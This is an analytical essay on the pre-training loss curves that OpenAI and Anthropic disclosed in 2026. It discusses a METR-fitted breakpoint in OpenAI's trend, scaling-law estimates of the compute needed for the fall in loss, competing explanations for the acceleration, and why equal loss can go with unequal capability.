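Pachocki describes training a language model as training a compressor. A program can store text in less space by giving short codes to the tokens to which a model assigns a high probability, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. Dividing the loss by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, gives the average number of bits per token. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 1.10 bits.

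OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has used code from its internal codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that public benchmark questions, or close variants of them, often appear in training data, so a high score may reflect memorization more than ability.

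Most of the values in the table come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of both companies' charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column is e^(−loss), the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
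| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

All of these losses are far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 to 1.82, but they don't contradict it. That floor applies to Chinchilla's mixture of ordinary text, and code is more predictable than that text because it has a strict grammar and repeats the same names.

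Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). It began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's models started to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

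### A bend in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models by date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, METR also gives a range of about four to ten times for the speedup, depending on the method used to fit the trend.

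The ratio is the least certain part of this finding. Most of the fall before 2026 came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which lowered the loss by about 0.08. Starting the record at GPT-4 would mean dividing by a slope close to zero, which could give a ratio far above seven. The later slope doesn't have this problem, but it comes from less than a year of models.

Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in compute brings ever smaller yearly drops in loss, so the loss should have been falling more slowly by 2026, not faster. Under the 2020 law of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering a loss of 0.90 by 0.022 takes about 1.6 times the compute, while lowering it by 0.156 takes about 45 times. A sevenfold change in slope therefore implies a very large change in how fast OpenAI's effective compute was growing.

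### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's losses in reply to Pachocki. The values are much smaller than OpenAI's.

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
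| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | latest release | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, which is roughly twice as fast. But the comparison favors the recent period because it ends with an unreleased model. METR also thinks that Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of this difference to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

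Claude's lower losses don't mean that it predicts code better than GPT, because each company used its own codebase, and one may contain far more repetitive code than the other. Loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits text. If one tokenizer splits a word into two tokens and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 per token. If another tokenizer keeps the word whole, an equally good model gives it a probability of 0.25, and the loss is 1.39 per token.

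Percentage falls in total loss don't show which company improved more, because only the reducible loss can fall and nobody knows either company's floor. The total loss fell by 26 per cent from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's unreleased model and by 28 per cent from Claude 1 to Anthropic's. If the floor were 0.6 for OpenAI's code and 0.15 for Anthropic's, OpenAI would have removed 66 per cent of its reducible loss and Anthropic 54 per cent. With floors of 0.3 and 0.2, the figures would be 37 per cent for OpenAI and 78 per cent for Anthropic.

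Mowshowitz argues that this doesn't matter much at first, because the most useful information is how loss changes from one model to the next within a company. Comparing companies would require running their models on the same text and correcting for their tokenizers.

### What the dates hide

The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows that, apart from GPT-4.5, customers waited almost three years for a base model that was much better at predicting OpenAI's code. It would be evidence of poor returns to compute only if OpenAI had greatly increased its compute during those years, but Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of OpenAI's leading model only about doubled between GPT-4 and early 2026. A date axis can replace a logarithmic compute axis only while compute grows at a steady rate. On a logarithmic compute axis, those three years would take up about a third of the width of a tenfold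 increase.

A company can also use better training methods to make a model cheaper without lowering its loss. On a chart of loss by date, the company then seems to make no progress.

Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart as evidence that pre-training was not plateauing, then asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. He is right that the recent fall in loss contradicts a plateau. The compute figures are just as important, because without them nobody can tell whether the 2026 loss was better than, worse than, or about the same as a scaling law predicts.

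OpenAI's chart also dates each model by its release or evaluation, not by when its training ended. If OpenAI held one model back for months after training it, then released the next one promptly, the chart would show faster improvement than the researchers achieved.

Anthropic has disclosed slightly more about its compute. 机器之心 reports that its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than five times Forethought's figure for GPT-4. It also reports that Kaplan attributes most of the recent capability gains to better algorithms. On a plot of loss against FLOP, Anthropic's latest models might therefore sit close together horizontally, with each new one lower than the last.

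Such a chart would still mix the effects of compute, new methods and new training data. To separate them, a company would need to publish the losses of several models of different sizes trained with one recipe, as Marin did with Delphi.

### How much compute the fall is worth

Outsiders can turn the question round and ask how much extra compute a scaling law would require for the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to the 0.76 of GPT-6.2 Astra. With a floor E and an exponent κ, the answer is

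compute multiple = ((0.91 − E) ÷ (0.76 − E))^(1/κ)

| Assumed floor | Assumed exponent | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 0.154 | 73 |
| 0.7 | 0.154 | 3,400 |

The first row uses the 2020 law, and the others use the exponent from Chinchilla's published constants. Raising the assumed floor from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly quadruples the answer, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 multiplies the answer by almost 50. All of these floors are consistent with the record, which requires only that the floor be below 0.732, the lowest loss that OpenAI has reached. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself named the unknown floor as one of four difficulties with using loss to compare developers.

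Both exponents also come from models that other teams trained and tested on ordinary text, so loss on OpenAI's code may respond to compute quite differently.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check, because Ord puts its training compute at ten times that of GPT-4. For that increase, the laws in the first three rows predict a loss between 0.79 and 0.82. The measured loss was 0.876, which the same laws predict at only about twice GPT-4's compute. Either GPT-4.5's loss was well above what its own scaling law predicted, or the borrowed laws overstate how much compute lowers the loss on this text. The comparison at least makes it more plausible that the disappointment reported in 2024 extended to the model's loss. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the loss it predicted before the run.

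If GPT-4.5 trained normally, ten times the compute lowers the loss only from 0.91 to 0.876. Reaching 0.76 through compute alone would then take more than 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, wherever the loss floor lies. No company could have supplied that much, so most of the fall in 2026 must have come from better methods and data. If GPT-4.5 was a flawed run, extra compute could explain a much larger share of the fall.

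### Why loss fell faster in 2026

The most ordinary explanation comes from gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026, OpenAI had a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that point. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time to train again at a larger scale with compute it had not been using.

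This explanation is plausible. If training compute normally grows fourfold each year and better algorithms add another factor of three, a two-year delay would leave a 144-fold (16 × 9) backlog in effective compute. That is more than the 19, 37 or 73 times in the table, though far less than 3,400. A backlog would also explain why Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's, since Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 and left it less to catch up on.

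gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. That seems fair. A backlog that arrives all at once produces a steep fall even if neither the scaling law nor the pace of research has changed.

Alternatively, AI systems may have begun to speed up the research that lowers loss. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. His post also quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research has come from using compute more efficiently. More efficient training would lower the loss for the same number of operations, so this explanation is consistent with what Anthropic has disclosed about its compute.

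The timing is a problem for this explanation, though. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If he believed AI had already caused most of the 2026 fall, he would presumably have said the burst had already begun. The explanation also doesn't account for the sharper bend at OpenAI, since Anthropic's researchers use AI too.

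The two explanations can both be partly true, because AI may have helped researchers clear the backlog. If the backlog is the main cause, it will run out and the loss should start to fall more slowly within a few models. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the steep fall should continue for longer and might become steeper. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased model is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, but one more data point isn't enough to show which cause is the main one.

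Toby Ord raises a third possibility, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. The small sample matters less here than it would in an opinion poll, because every model was tested on the same text. A few unusually easy files would lower the loss of all 13 models, and could create a bend in the curve only if they were especially easy for the later ones.

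OpenAI's change of tokenizer may also explain part of the flat stretch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for the switch. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so its tokens tend to cover more text. As in the example of the split word, this would raise the loss per token of an equally good model. If OpenAI made no correction, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o was larger than the chart shows. But this error can't explain the fall that began two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

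Ord's objection to the choice of text is harder to dismiss. Developers have been training their models on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (November 2026), using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses rose and fell together closely, and he concluded that the choice of code doesn't matter much.

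This evidence is useful, but it doesn't rule out a problem with OpenAI's chart. OpenAI could easily check whether its base models' loss on web text also bends in February 2026, but Ivanov couldn't because he didn't have the models.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that developers can deliberately make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pre-training. A change in training recipe between two models could have the same effect unintentionally.

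On this evidence, delayed scaling and stored-up research are the best starting point for explaining the bend. They account for its date and for Anthropic's smoother curve, and they are large enough under most of the assumed floors. Measurement problems may have distorted the size of the bend, but only a large one would produce a fall of 0.15.

### Equal loss and unequal capability

The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss record includes some of the years when its products improved most. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

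| Model | Loss on its developer's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost equal losses, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on the base model, before reinforcement learning begins, so a new product built on an old base model has the same loss however much the product improves. This may have happened with GPT-4o and o1.

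GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Pachocki proposed a limit on loss that developers should not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

The scores are less precise than their decimal places imply because, according to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This affects comparisons between the companies more than comparisons within one company. It does not undermine the main finding, since both companies' models gained more than 10 points with almost no change in loss.

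Loss and capability also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated with reasoning models on three of its four measures. On the fourth, which came from a test called WeirdML, progress followed a single straight line. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

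Capability accelerated while OpenAI's loss was flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index showed a corresponding change in trend. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation on 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. They said that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of output tokens to work through a problem. Improving either ability can raise benchmark scores, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

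On this account, the first reasoning models made much better use of long outputs without predicting text any better, while the models of 2026 predicted text better but gained less from better use of long outputs. Together, the two sources of improvement could produce steady progress even though each advanced in bursts. METR calls the note a possible explanation and gave it less review than a full report, so it is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require scores for the same models with different limits on output length.

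Ivanov tried to measure how much open models improve without any change in loss. He took 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrected their losses for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a straight-line formula:

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c is the expected difference in score between two models with the same loss that were released a year apart. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast as progress overall, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent.

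The formula accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov used a different kind of text to measure loss. But 19 models is a small sample, and he had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his hardware. He also isn't sure that the estimate applies to closed models, or that it would hold if developers could no longer lower the loss and so put all their effort into the later stages of training.

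OpenAI's record gives some reason for that doubt. OpenAI gained the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in less than a year, about three times Ivanov's rate, although Anthropic's version of the index may not have quite the same scale. In that period OpenAI first applied large-scale reinforcement learning to reasoning, and a new method may bring its largest gains early. Ivanov's models all came later, after other developers had adopted the method.
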